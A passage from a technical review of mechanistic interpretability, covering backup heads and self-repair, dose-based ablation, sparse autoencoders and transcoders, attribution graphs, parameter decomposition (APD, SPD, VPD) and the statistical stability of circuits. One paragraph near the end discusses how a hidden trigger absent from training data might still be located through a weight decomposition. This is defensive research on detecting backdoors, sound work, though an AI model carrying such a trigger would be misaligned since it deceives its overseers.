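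However, the gap between 0.941 and 0.665 understates how informative the intact model is. Correlating each head's activity with that of the name movers scored 0.93, and measuring how much each head attends to the right name scored 0.96. The proof doesn't rule out these methods, because they use relations between heads or knowledge of the task. Also, only four of the eight backups were among conditional co-ablation's top eight heads, so a researcher with no labels would have had to check more than eight heads to find them all.

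Squaring may explain some of the missing backups. Because $\mathcal{E}$ grows with the square of the change, a strong head whose effect rises from 1.0 to 1.1 gains 0.21 points, as much as a dormant head whose effect rises from 0 to 0.46. When Gong and colleagues divided the two sizes instead of subtracting them, the score rose to 0.984 and all eight backups were in the top 20. The ratio seems worth calculating as well for weak backups, although the improvement was not statistically significant and division is unstable when the effect in the intact model is close to zero.

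Evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve tests of four kinds of heads, the method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of compensation in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. *Where Animacy Lives* also reports a circuit for which researchers found no backup.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits that handle whether a noun refers to something living. After removing each circuit's connections, the researchers repeated the search with EAP-IG. In all four models, the best remaining circuit reproduced almost none of the behaviour. This rules out a strong, compact backup that EAP-IG can detect, but not one spread thinly over many connections.

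The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that someone has to supply the primary set. This is a minor problem when the weak mechanism is a backup for a strong one, because ordinary attribution will usually find the strong one. The set can also be incomplete. The method still scored 0.94 with only one of the three name movers, although adding four irrelevant heads to the full set reduced the score to 0.74. Supplying the set is harder when the mechanism of interest is the one with a backup, because its own measured effect is then small and nothing identifies it as a member of the primary set.

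### Compensation as a constant influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which appear to compensate for an ablation do the same thing before and after it. In their view, a later component always opposes an earlier one, and an ablation only removes that opposition. Copy suppression works this way, and they propose that much other self-repair does too.

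To test this, they vary the strength of the earlier component's signal instead of removing it outright. They take two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. If the component's activation is $a$ on the current prompt and $a'$ on its partner, with an average of $m$, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose which. If the activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation has a dose of −2, well past a complete swap. For another pair of prompts it could have a completely different dose, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

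At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure the effect $E$ of a later component, defined as how much the right answer loses when they replace that component's activation with its value on the partner prompt. They propose that

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

"Own" is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on the earlier component's signal. A negative gain means the later component helps the right answer less, or opposes it more, as the signal gets stronger.

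They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they dosed the one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then examined 81 later units, mostly neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had gains reliably different from zero, and 52 of those gains were negative. On the IOI task, seven of the ten later heads they examined fitted the law, all with negative gains. L10H7 had by far the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.886, while the five backup heads among the seven had gains between −0.02 and −0.13.

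These counts are better evidence that the components respond to the dose than that the response is linear. The test for the 68 units checked only whether the slope was zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the effects at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. But curves through the same three points predicted them considerably better, so the response is somewhat curved even within this range. The response levels off at doses below −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1. They also studied only one main task and selected units with interpretable weights, so the proportion of negative gains may differ for other tasks and units.

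### Whether the two accounts conflict

Gong and colleagues describe heads that become important after an ablation, whereas Ahmad and colleagues describe an influence that was already present. Both descriptions can be true of the same component. Suppose a component's own effect is 0.5 and its gain is −0.5. At a dose of 1, in the ordinary run, its total effect is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. At a dose of 0, its total effect is 0.5. Someone who compared only these two conditions would call the component a dormant backup.

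The backup in Gong and colleagues' own proof is of this kind. Its effect is the output with it minus the output without it, or $1 - q$, which is a straight line with an own effect of 1 and a gain of −1 if $q$ is allowed to take values between 0 and 1. Different values of own and gain produce the other cases:

| Own | Gain | Effect at dose 1 | Effect at dose 0 | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Dormant backup |
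| 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | Opponent released by the ablation |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Weak helper that becomes stronger |

Conditional co-ablation should give the released opponent a low score, because the size of its effect shrinks from 0.9 to 0. Such heads can contribute as much to the compensation as the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined direct effect of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. Researchers therefore need the sign of each change as well as its size to account for all the compensation.

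The accounts would conflict over a backup that works like a switch, with no response until the primary signal falls below some level. Gong and colleagues' data show little sign of one. They reduced the output of the name movers in steps of 25 percent and measured how much removing a backup then harmed the model's performance. The average harm rose almost perfectly linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. It was positive even before any reduction, so these backups were helping the right answer in the intact model. A negative gain means that they help less when the name movers are strong, not that they oppose the answer.

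However, averaging can make abrupt switching look like a linear response. If a head switches on at a dose of 0.8 for one prompt and 0.3 for another, its average response over many prompts will be gradual. Averaging over heads can have the same effect, and Ahmad and colleagues averaged over both eight heads and multiple prompts.

A better experiment would measure one backup at a time on individual prompts, at closely spaced doses. For a component with no effect at dose 1 and an effect of 0.5 at dose 0, the predictions would be:

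| Dose | Constant gain of −0.5 | Switch that starts at dose 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doses just below 1 are the most informative because they barely disturb the model and the predictions already differ. A dose slightly above 1 would also help, although the response might level off there as it does below −1. The experiment should hold layer normalisation and any other compensating head fixed. Ahmad and colleagues found that L11H10's response was curved until they also controlled L10H7, which made it nearly linear.

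A follow-up experiment should also compare dosing with ordinary removal. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable gain for the backup head L10H6, but Gong and colleagues found that its direct effect rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. This may be because dosing changes which name the name movers copy, while removal stops them copying any name. If L10H6 responds only to whether a name has been copied, it could react to removal but not to dosing. The discrepancy may also be less serious than it looks, because all ten heads had reliable gains when Ahmad and colleagues measured against a different reference.

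Whether backups have a constant gain or act as switches would affect how researchers search for weak mechanisms. If most have a constant gain, a small reduction in the primary signal is enough to reveal them, and the model stays close to its ordinary state. A switch wouldn't respond to a small reduction, so researchers would have to remove most of the primary signal to find it. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the size of the gain tends to be larger when the later component's input weights align with what the earlier one writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). Researchers could use this alignment to shortlist pairs of components without any ablation, though it doesn't give the sign of the gain.

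### Recovering the hidden contribution

When the compensating components are known, a researcher can hold them at their ordinary activations while removing the mechanism. In the earlier examples, where a backup supplies 1.8 or an opponent stops subtracting 1.8, this raises the measured effect from 0.2 to the full 2.0. Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backups in the IOI task, which raised the measured effect of removing the name movers from 0.28 to about 0.85. This is still far below the name movers' direct effect of 2.52, because other heads could still compensate. Holding every later component fixed would give the direct effect, but would also exclude any useful contribution that later components make using the mechanism's output.

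When the compensating component is unknown, Rushing and Nanda's measure is a reasonable place to start. A component with a large direct effect and a small ablation effect probably has a backup or an opposing component, and can serve as the primary set for conditional co-ablation. The measure requires no prior knowledge of the circuit. It can miss mechanisms that act only through later components, like the look-ahead that Leela's final layer overrides, because these may have little direct effect.

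The remaining option is to remove components in pairs. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test them all. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs, and testing them takes a lot of compute but is possible on a few prompts. There are far too many neurons to test every pair. Even a complete search of pairs would miss a gate with three interchangeable components, because the one that remains is enough to keep the output unchanged.

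## Mechanisms spread over many components or sharing them

Removing heads or neurons in pairs is only useful if they are the right units to remove. They are convenient because the architecture defines them, but training need not give each mechanism its own head or neuron. Suppose a weak mechanism adds 0.2 to the logit difference through ten neurons, 0.02 each, and each neuron also adds 0.30 as part of the dominant heuristic. Each neuron then scores 0.32, so a search would probably find all ten. But a researcher would describe each one by its role in the heuristic, which accounts for 94 percent of its effect. The explanation would omit the weak mechanism even though the circuit contains it, and changing the search threshold would not help.

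### More features than dimensions

Neurons serve several functions partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Only two directions can be fully independent in two dimensions, but a network can represent five features there if their directions overlap. This works when few features are active at once.

The overlap between feature directions especially distorts weak signals. In a toy model from 2022, a network with five features and two dimensions can arrange them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so 31 percent of one feature's value is added to the reading of the next. If a feature has a true value of 0.2 and its neighbour is active at 4.0, the reading is 1.44. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by only about 3 percent, but 3 percent of 4.0 is 0.12, still more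 than half of the weak feature's value. A network can remove this interference by ignoring readings below some threshold, but it would also lose genuine readings of that size.

### Small contributions that decide an answer together

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a 2024 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, describes how language models do simple arithmetic through many modest contributions from individual neurons. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern and raise the logits of all the answers that fit it. For 47 + 35, one neuron might raise the logits of answers in the eighties, and another might raise those of answers that end in 2. Neither neuron is enough to select 82, but 82 is the only answer whose logit both neurons raise.

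To test this account, they removed groups of neurons whose patterns matched a given prompt. Accuracy fell considerably more than when they removed the same number of other important neurons. Each neuron contributed only a small share, so removing them as a group was informative, as with the five attention heads that carried a planned rhyme in Gemma-3-27B.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found something similar in how models recall facts. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of many words associated with it, while others attend to "country" and raise the logits of many country names. Both groups raise the logit of "Italy". Some heads do both. A score for the whole head would combine the two contributions, and the researchers could separate them only by splitting each head's output according to the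 token it came from.

A later paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), found that several models represent numbers on a helix and add them by manipulating it. Neurons that seem to implement separate heuristics could therefore be parts of a more regular computation. A researcher could count a hundred such neurons as a hundred weak mechanisms or as one strong mechanism, depending on the units they start with.

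### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder learns new units by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction in a large learned dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. Training makes the error small while allowing only a few features to be active at a time. The dictionary can have many more entries than the activation has dimensions, so it can separate features in superposition.

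A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs.

Dictionary learning has an advantage for isolating weak mechanisms because, in its standard form, training depends only on how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, not on effects on the model's final output. A feature with a large activation can therefore get a dictionary entry even if it barely changes any prediction.

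The disadvantage is that features compete for dictionary entries. Including a feature that is active with size $a$ on a fraction $q$ of tokens reduces the average squared error by roughly $q a^2$. A feature of size 1 on every tenth token reduces the error by 0.1, while one of size 5 on one token in a million reduces it by only 0.000025, so the dictionary should include almost any common feature instead. This is a deduction from the objective, but it fits an older result. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in a dictionary with 34 million entries, although the model could name them all.

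Entries do seem to be scarce in practice. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on a small language model, and nearly all the entries were in use at both sizes. Some of the larger dictionary's extra entries were narrower versions of features already in the smaller one, a problem called feature splitting. A larger dictionary therefore gives a rare feature a better chance of getting an entry, but many of the extra entries can go to variants of common features.

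The amount of training data also limits which mechanisms these transcoders can isolate. They were trained on 500 million tokens. A mechanism that operates on one token in a million would have occurred about 500 times in that data, and one that operates on one in a billion would probably not have occurred at all.

### How large the error is

Whatever the dictionary leaves out goes into the error. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this on a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, whose loss on ordinary text was 2.71. They replaced its MLPs with transcoders and recorded how much the loss rose:

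| Transcoders | Replacement | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained one layer at a time | One MLP | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Trained one layer at a time | All four MLPs | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Trained together on the original model's activations | All four, each with its original input | As low as 0.18 |
| Trained together on the original model's activations | All four, each with the errors of earlier layers | 2.9 to 3.5 |

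In the example with a strong heuristic, removing the weak mechanism raised the loss by 0.0033. The smallest error in the table is about 40 times as large. The dictionary hasn't necessarily lost the mechanism, since errors can arise elsewhere, but it could lose the mechanism completely without noticeably changing the total error. Judging by the last row, transcoders trained together also learn something that works only under the conditions of their training, so their features may not correspond to anything the MLP does.

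Errors are large in bigger models too. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer in GPT-4. The model's loss rose to the level it would have reached with about 10 percent of its training compute.

### Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

An attribution graph traces a single prediction through a model's learned features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) build one from a cross-layer transcoder. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for that prompt, so the direct effects add linearly.

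To account for the actual prediction, the graph also needs error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's at each layer and position. An error node has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace what produced it. A weak mechanism whose features are missing from the dictionary may therefore appear as a small unexplained input partway through the model.

A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. They rank nodes by their total influence on the output, direct and indirect, and keep enough of them to account for a chosen fraction of that influence, commonly 80 percent. Pruning could again remove a mechanism with a 4.8 percent share entirely, especially if it is divided among several features. Fixing the attention patterns also excludes mechanisms that work by changing where a head attends.

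Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs are presumably more likely to give such insight when a prediction depends on a few strong pathways.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It tries to write all of a network's weights as a sum of parts, such that any given input needs only a few. If a model stores the fact that the sky is blue, some part of the weights should matter on prompts about the sky and be removable on all others, even if that part spans many neurons and several layers.

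Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its training has three objectives:

- Faithfulness: the parts must add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: on each batch of inputs, gradient attribution scores every part, and the highest-scoring parts alone must reproduce the network's output.
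- Simplicity: each part should use as few directions and layers as possible.

Tests of APD used small networks whose mechanisms were already known. One network had 40 features in 10 dimensions, and APD found a part for each feature that pointed in almost exactly the right direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.996) but was about 6 percent too small. Another network had 50 neurons and computed 100 simple functions, one per input. APD recovered a part for each function, even though each neuron took part in several. It also worked, with more imperfections, when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

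Some of the parts APD recovered also carried a piece of a second function, so removing them damaged the model's output on inputs that seemed unrelated. All 100 functions had the same form and size, so the experiment shows that APD can separate mechanisms that share neurons but doesn't test whether it can separate a weak mechanism from a strong one.

APD's training objectives suggest that it would often fail to isolate weak mechanisms. It trains a part to reproduce the model's output only on inputs where that part is among the highest-scoring. The faithfulness objective requires the parts to include the weights of a weak mechanism that never ranks that high, but nothing pushes APD to collect those weights into a single part. They could end up in a part that is never selected or as small additions to several stronger ones. Gradient scores can also be misleadingly low because of saturation,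 so APD could fail to select even a strong mechanism.

Each part in APD is as large as the whole network, which rules out large models. A successor from later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. Such a matrix reads a single direction from its input and writes a single direction to its output, so two vectors are enough to store it. SPD also replaces the gradient scores. A second network predicts a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every part at every token, and training tests the prediction by scaling each part by

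$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

with $r$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A part with $g = 1$ stays intact. A part with $g = 0$ can take any strength from nothing to full, and the output should not change.

Tests that remove parts at random miss errors that cancel. Suppose a decomposition marks 100 parts as unneeded on some input, although 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and scaling them randomly typically shifts it by only 0.3. But removing just the 50 that subtract raises it by 5.0. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without guarding against such selective removal, they could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the model perform worse than random.

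### Choosing the worst removals

Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for those combinations during training. Besides drawing $r$ at random, it uses gradient ascent to find values that change the output as much as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of the 67-million-parameter model. The training loss was

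$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms are the KL divergences from the original output under the worst and random removals. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ adds up the causal importances, which keeps the number of needed parts low. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ further penalises parts that are needed often. $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

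About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts were in use at the end of training, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Varying the number of available parts from half to four times that total hardly changed the number in use, so the method apparently avoids feature splitting.

Many of the parts are spread across several heads. In the second layer, one head gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, and most researchers would call it the previous-token head. VPD found a pair of parts, one for queries and one for keys, that produces attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it. The same query part also works with a different key part, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Several heads therefore share the previous-token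 mechanism, and the head named after it also does other things, so both kinds of mismatch occur in a real language model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, once by simply deleting everything else and once with the worst removals as the test:

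| Parts kept | Everything else deleted | Worst removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts provide an appealing explanation. They carry the princess's gender to the next position and register that a verb has just occurred. But they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a warning sign because it means some of the deleted parts favour other words. The remaining 144 parts mostly suppress those other words, so they are unnecessary when a search deletes everything else at once.

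In another example, the effect is almost exactly as large as in the running example. The model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547, and removing two attention-output parts in the last layer lowers this to 0.498, a drop of 0.20 in log odds. Both parts survived in a graph of 158 parts tested against the worst removals, so the method can keep a contribution of 0.2 when the predicted probability is close to 50%.

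The decomposition has clear failures. Deleting every part with zero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, so contributions counted as unneeded on individual tokens still matter in total. A 20-step search for harmful removals produces a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 160-step search produces 25. Deleting all the weights produces 67. Some parts also combine two unrelated computations, one for positive and one for negative values of the direction they read.

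It isn't clear how much of this robustness to require. In a network with superposition, inactive mechanisms each contribute a little interference, and a thorough enough search can keep those whose interference pushes in one direction and remove the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this during evaluation by making the same removals for every input in a batch, so that the search can't exploit the quirks of a single input.

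### Whether a small effect gets its own part

Bushnaq and colleagues say that shortening the description of a model first removes the parts that affect its output least. They do not give or measure a size at which this happens. The rough estimate that follows is inferred from the training loss.

Marking a part as fully needed on a token costs

$$0.0002 + 0.0001 \log_2(1 + s)$$

where $s$ is the number of tokens in the batch that need it. Each batch has 32,768 tokens. The cost per use is therefore 0.0003 for a part needed once per batch and 0.0017 for a part needed on every token. In return, the part has to reduce the KL divergence by at least as much.

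| Second mechanism | Divergence if removed | Cost per use | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 on every input, beside a heuristic that adds 4.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | Left out |
| Adds 4.0 on 5 inputs in 100, alone | 0.60 | 0.0013 | Kept |

Rarely used parts therefore incur a slightly smaller penalty per use, the opposite of what happens in a dictionary with a limited number of entries. Mechanisms that are weak everywhere are the ones at risk, but they are not always lost. Where the model gives two answers similar probabilities, a shift of 0.2 changes the divergence by about 0.005, which is enough to offset the penalty. VPD could therefore mark such a mechanism as needed on these close predictions and leave it out where one answer is much more probable.

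The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. A mechanism usually needs a part in more than one matrix, and each part adds a penalty. Removing other parts at the same time also disturbs the output, which can make a small contribution more or less useful than it would be alone.

Leaving a mechanism out doesn't delete its weights, because the parts and the remainder still have to add up to the original model. The weights can go to three places:

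- A part of their own that is rarely or never marked as needed.
- The remainder. Without it, the loss is 2.72 instead of 2.71, and a difference of 0.01 is room enough for several mechanisms worth 0.0033.
- A stronger part that is needed on the same tokens.

The third possibility seems the likeliest where it can happen, since the strong part already incurs a penalty and including the weak effect in it adds none. This is limited when the parts are rank-one matrices, because two such matrices can merge into one only if they read the same direction or write the same direction. If they read the same direction, the same signal drives both, and there may be little reason to call them separate mechanisms. If they write the same direction but respond to different inputs, merging them hides a real distinction. The penalty on frequent use is meant to prevent this, because two parts needed on different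 tokens incur a smaller penalty than a single part needed on all of them. For a very rare mechanism, however, the reduction is tiny when averaged over a batch, so training may never split them.

In an OR gate, where either part can back up the other, at least one has to count as needed, but the optimal solution marks only one. The backup gets its own part only if it is needed on other inputs. By contrast, two independent parts that cancel each other out both count as needed, since removing either alone would change the output.

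Some direct evidence shows that rare mechanisms can get their own parts. VPD found six parts in one MLP matrix that respond almost only to the beginnings of emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one of them, and the model began to complete emoticons with a surprised face, with limited effects on other text. They chose this task because its parts looked so clean, so the result doesn't show that such clean separation is typical.

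### What each method requires

The table compares the methods by the conditions under which a weak mechanism gets its own unit. The conditions in every row but the first are deduced from the training objectives.

| Units | Condition for a separate unit |
|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | The mechanism has a head or neuron mostly to itself |
| Autoencoder or transcoder features | Its activation is large enough and common enough to earn a dictionary entry, whatever its effect on the output |
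| APD parts | It is among the highest-scoring parts on some inputs |
| SPD parts | Random removal changes the output by more than the cost of keeping it |
| VPD parts | The same, but for the worst removals, and no stronger part on the same tokens can absorb it |

A mechanism that is strong on few inputs is therefore a better candidate for parameter decomposition than for a dictionary, provided the training text contains those inputs. VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens, so a mechanism used on one token in a billion would have appeared about 13 times. Even if the decomposition contains a part for such a mechanism, that part can go unexamined. Its average importance would be below one in a million, the cut-off Bushnaq and colleagues used for counting parts as in use, and their automatic labelling covered only the 10,000 parts that were active most often.

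A dictionary may be better than parameter decomposition at isolating a mechanism that is slightly active everywhere, because a small effect on the output doesn't hinder a dictionary. The obvious remedy for parameter decomposition is to reduce the penalty for keeping a part, but this makes the description longer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the single importance value with a scale that shows the level of detail at which each part becomes necessary, so that one decomposition could give both short and long descriptions. They also propose decomposing a model on a chosen subset of the data. Choosing inputs where the mechanism matters would increase both its effect per token and how often it appears during training.

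A hidden trigger that never appears in the training text meets none of the conditions that depend on data. It leaves no trace in a dictionary, but in a parameter decomposition its weights must still be in the parts or the remainder, though probably not together. If a suspicious input turns up later, a researcher can delete the remainder and the unused parts to see whether the behaviour goes away.

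## From scores to a circuit: sample size, thresholds and faithfulness

A researcher who has scored a model's units, whether heads, features or parts of the weights, still has to decide which ones belong in the explanation. Researchers usually average each unit's scores over a sample of inputs, keep the units above a cut-off, and accept the result as a circuit if it reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. This procedure can lose a weak mechanism even if every score is exact. Most studies of these choices use scores for edges, the connections between components, and GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them.

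### How many inputs an average needs

A patching effect on one input is repeatable, but effects differ between inputs. The average over 100 prompts is therefore only an estimate of the average over all prompts of that kind. To distinguish an edge's average effect from zero, a researcher needs roughly

$$n = (z_{\text{error}} + z_{\text{power}})^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

inputs, where $\mu$ is the mean effect and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across inputs. The two $z$ values are numbers of standard errors. One sets how far from zero an estimate has to be to count as real, and the other adds a margin so that real effects usually get that far.

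To keep the chance of any false positive across 32,000 edges at 5 percent, each edge needs an error rate of 0.05/32,000, or 1.6 in a million, so $z_{\text{error}}$ is about 4.80. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. The first factor in the formula is then about 32.

| How the effect varies | $\sigma/\mu$ | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the mean | 0.5 | 8 |
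| Standard deviation equal to the mean | 1 | 32 |
| Same size on 5% of inputs, otherwise zero | 4.4 | 605 |
| Same size on 1% of inputs, otherwise zero | 9.9 | 3,150 |
| Same size on 0.1% of inputs, otherwise zero | 31.6 | 31,800 |

The first two figures, 8 and 32 inputs, are somewhat too low because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few inputs. A t-test accounts for this and needs about 18 and 43 inputs, respectively.

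The number of inputs needed to test an edge depends only on the ratio of the effect's standard deviation to its mean, so a small effect doesn't need more data just because it is small. An edge that adds 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 needs the same 32 inputs as one that adds 4.0 with a standard deviation of 4.0. Searching the whole graph takes only about four times as many inputs as testing a single edge chosen in advance.

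Distinguishing a small effect from a cut-off is much harder than distinguishing it from zero. If the mean is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.15, the formula uses the gap of 0.05 instead of the mean. The ratio becomes 4, and the number of inputs needed rises from 32 to about 510.

### Effects that occur on few inputs

The effect would occur on about 32 of the 3,150 inputs in the table, far more than anyone needs to notice an effect of 4.0. The average requires 3,150 inputs because it mixes each active case with 99 inactive ones.

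The chance that $n$ random inputs include at least one active case is $1 - 0.99^n$, which reaches 95 percent at 299 inputs. A researcher who looks at each edge's largest scores could therefore find the effect with less than a tenth of the data. A single case could be a quirk of its prompt, so several are better. A 95 percent chance of at least five active cases requires 913 inputs, still less than a third of 3,150.

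An effect on 1 percent of inputs doesn't show up in the median or the 95th percentile, so the researcher has to look at the maximum or the top half percent.

Large scores also occur by chance. With 299 inputs and 32,000 edges, there are 9.6 million scores. Suppose an ordinary edge's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of its 299 scores would typically be about 1.4 above its mean, and the largest across all edges would be about 2.6 above. An effect of 4.0 would stand out, but one of 2.0 would not. Real scores may well have heavier tails, so large scores should be compared with the observed tails of other components of the same type. If the scores are gradient-based estimates, patching the top few inputs exactly is also worthwhile.

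Another option is to group the inputs by their scores. Each input has a list of 32,000 edge scores, and inputs that use the same unusual mechanism should have similar lists even if no single score is extreme. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. That is encouraging, but the families correspond to different prompt templates, each of which presumably covers far more than one input in 100. A cluster of five inputs among 913 would be harder to find and would need checking on new inputs of the same kind.

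### Circuits that change with the sample

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) give the most direct evidence of how much scores vary. They measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each input for two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model completes a range of years with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they used EAP to estimate the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

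The exact scores don't seem especially unstable, although Méloux and colleagues treat both results as signs of instability. If an effect's standard deviation is half its mean and its distribution is roughly normal, the effect has the same sign on about 98 percent of inputs, and 18 inputs are enough to detect it. The larger variation in the gradient scores is more of a problem because it at least quadruples the number of inputs needed.

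They then tested how much the resulting circuits vary. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one by bootstrap resampling, which picks inputs at random and allows repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

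The average index was 0.561 across eight combinations of model and task. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have this index if they shared 72 edges. Averages for individual combinations ranged from 0.33, for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, to 1.00, for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement.

Cut-offs can produce this much variation even when the scores are fairly precise. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Over 100 inputs, the standard error of its average is 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.19, the edge enters the circuit in 69 percent of samples. Two independent samples both include it 48 percent of the time, and at least one includes it 90 percent of the time. If every candidate edge were like this one, the circuits from two samples would have an overlap of about 0.53 (0.48/0.90). A weak mechanism can therefore appear in one published circuit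 and not in another, even when its effect is real and was measured well.

Some of the lowest overlaps are less informative. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings, and in a circuit of six edges, replacing one lowers the index to 0.71. These circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs, so they barely explain its behaviour. GPT-2 small on IOI is a fairer test, because its circuits gave a different answer from the full model on only 11 percent of inputs. Their average overlap was 0.67.

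The bootstrap results are also hard to reconcile with those for new data. The average overlap was 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Fresh samples should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, but for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66 percent of inputs under bootstrapping and on only 15 percent with fresh datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other respect, such as the number of inputs, so 0.561 shouldn't be taken as a general figure for how unstable circuits are.

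The choice of method adds further variation. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the search produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one circuit, 94 appeared in at least 30 percent of them, and 7 appeared in more than 80 percent. The search is therefore far from random, but very few edges appear under every combination of settings.

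Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. This threshold is sensible for claims about the whole circuit but would be a poor filter for individual edges, since those near the cut-off for inclusion are unstable by construction. They also propose that future methods penalise edges whose effects vary across inputs. This would make circuits more stable but would also remove mechanisms that are strong on few inputs, because their effects vary the most.

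### Different circuits for one mechanism

An overlap of 0.561 could mean that the search finds different mechanisms each time, or different parts of the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their copying task, using four bands of token frequency and a control with a natural mixture of tokens. They used three independent samples for each condition in each of the five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

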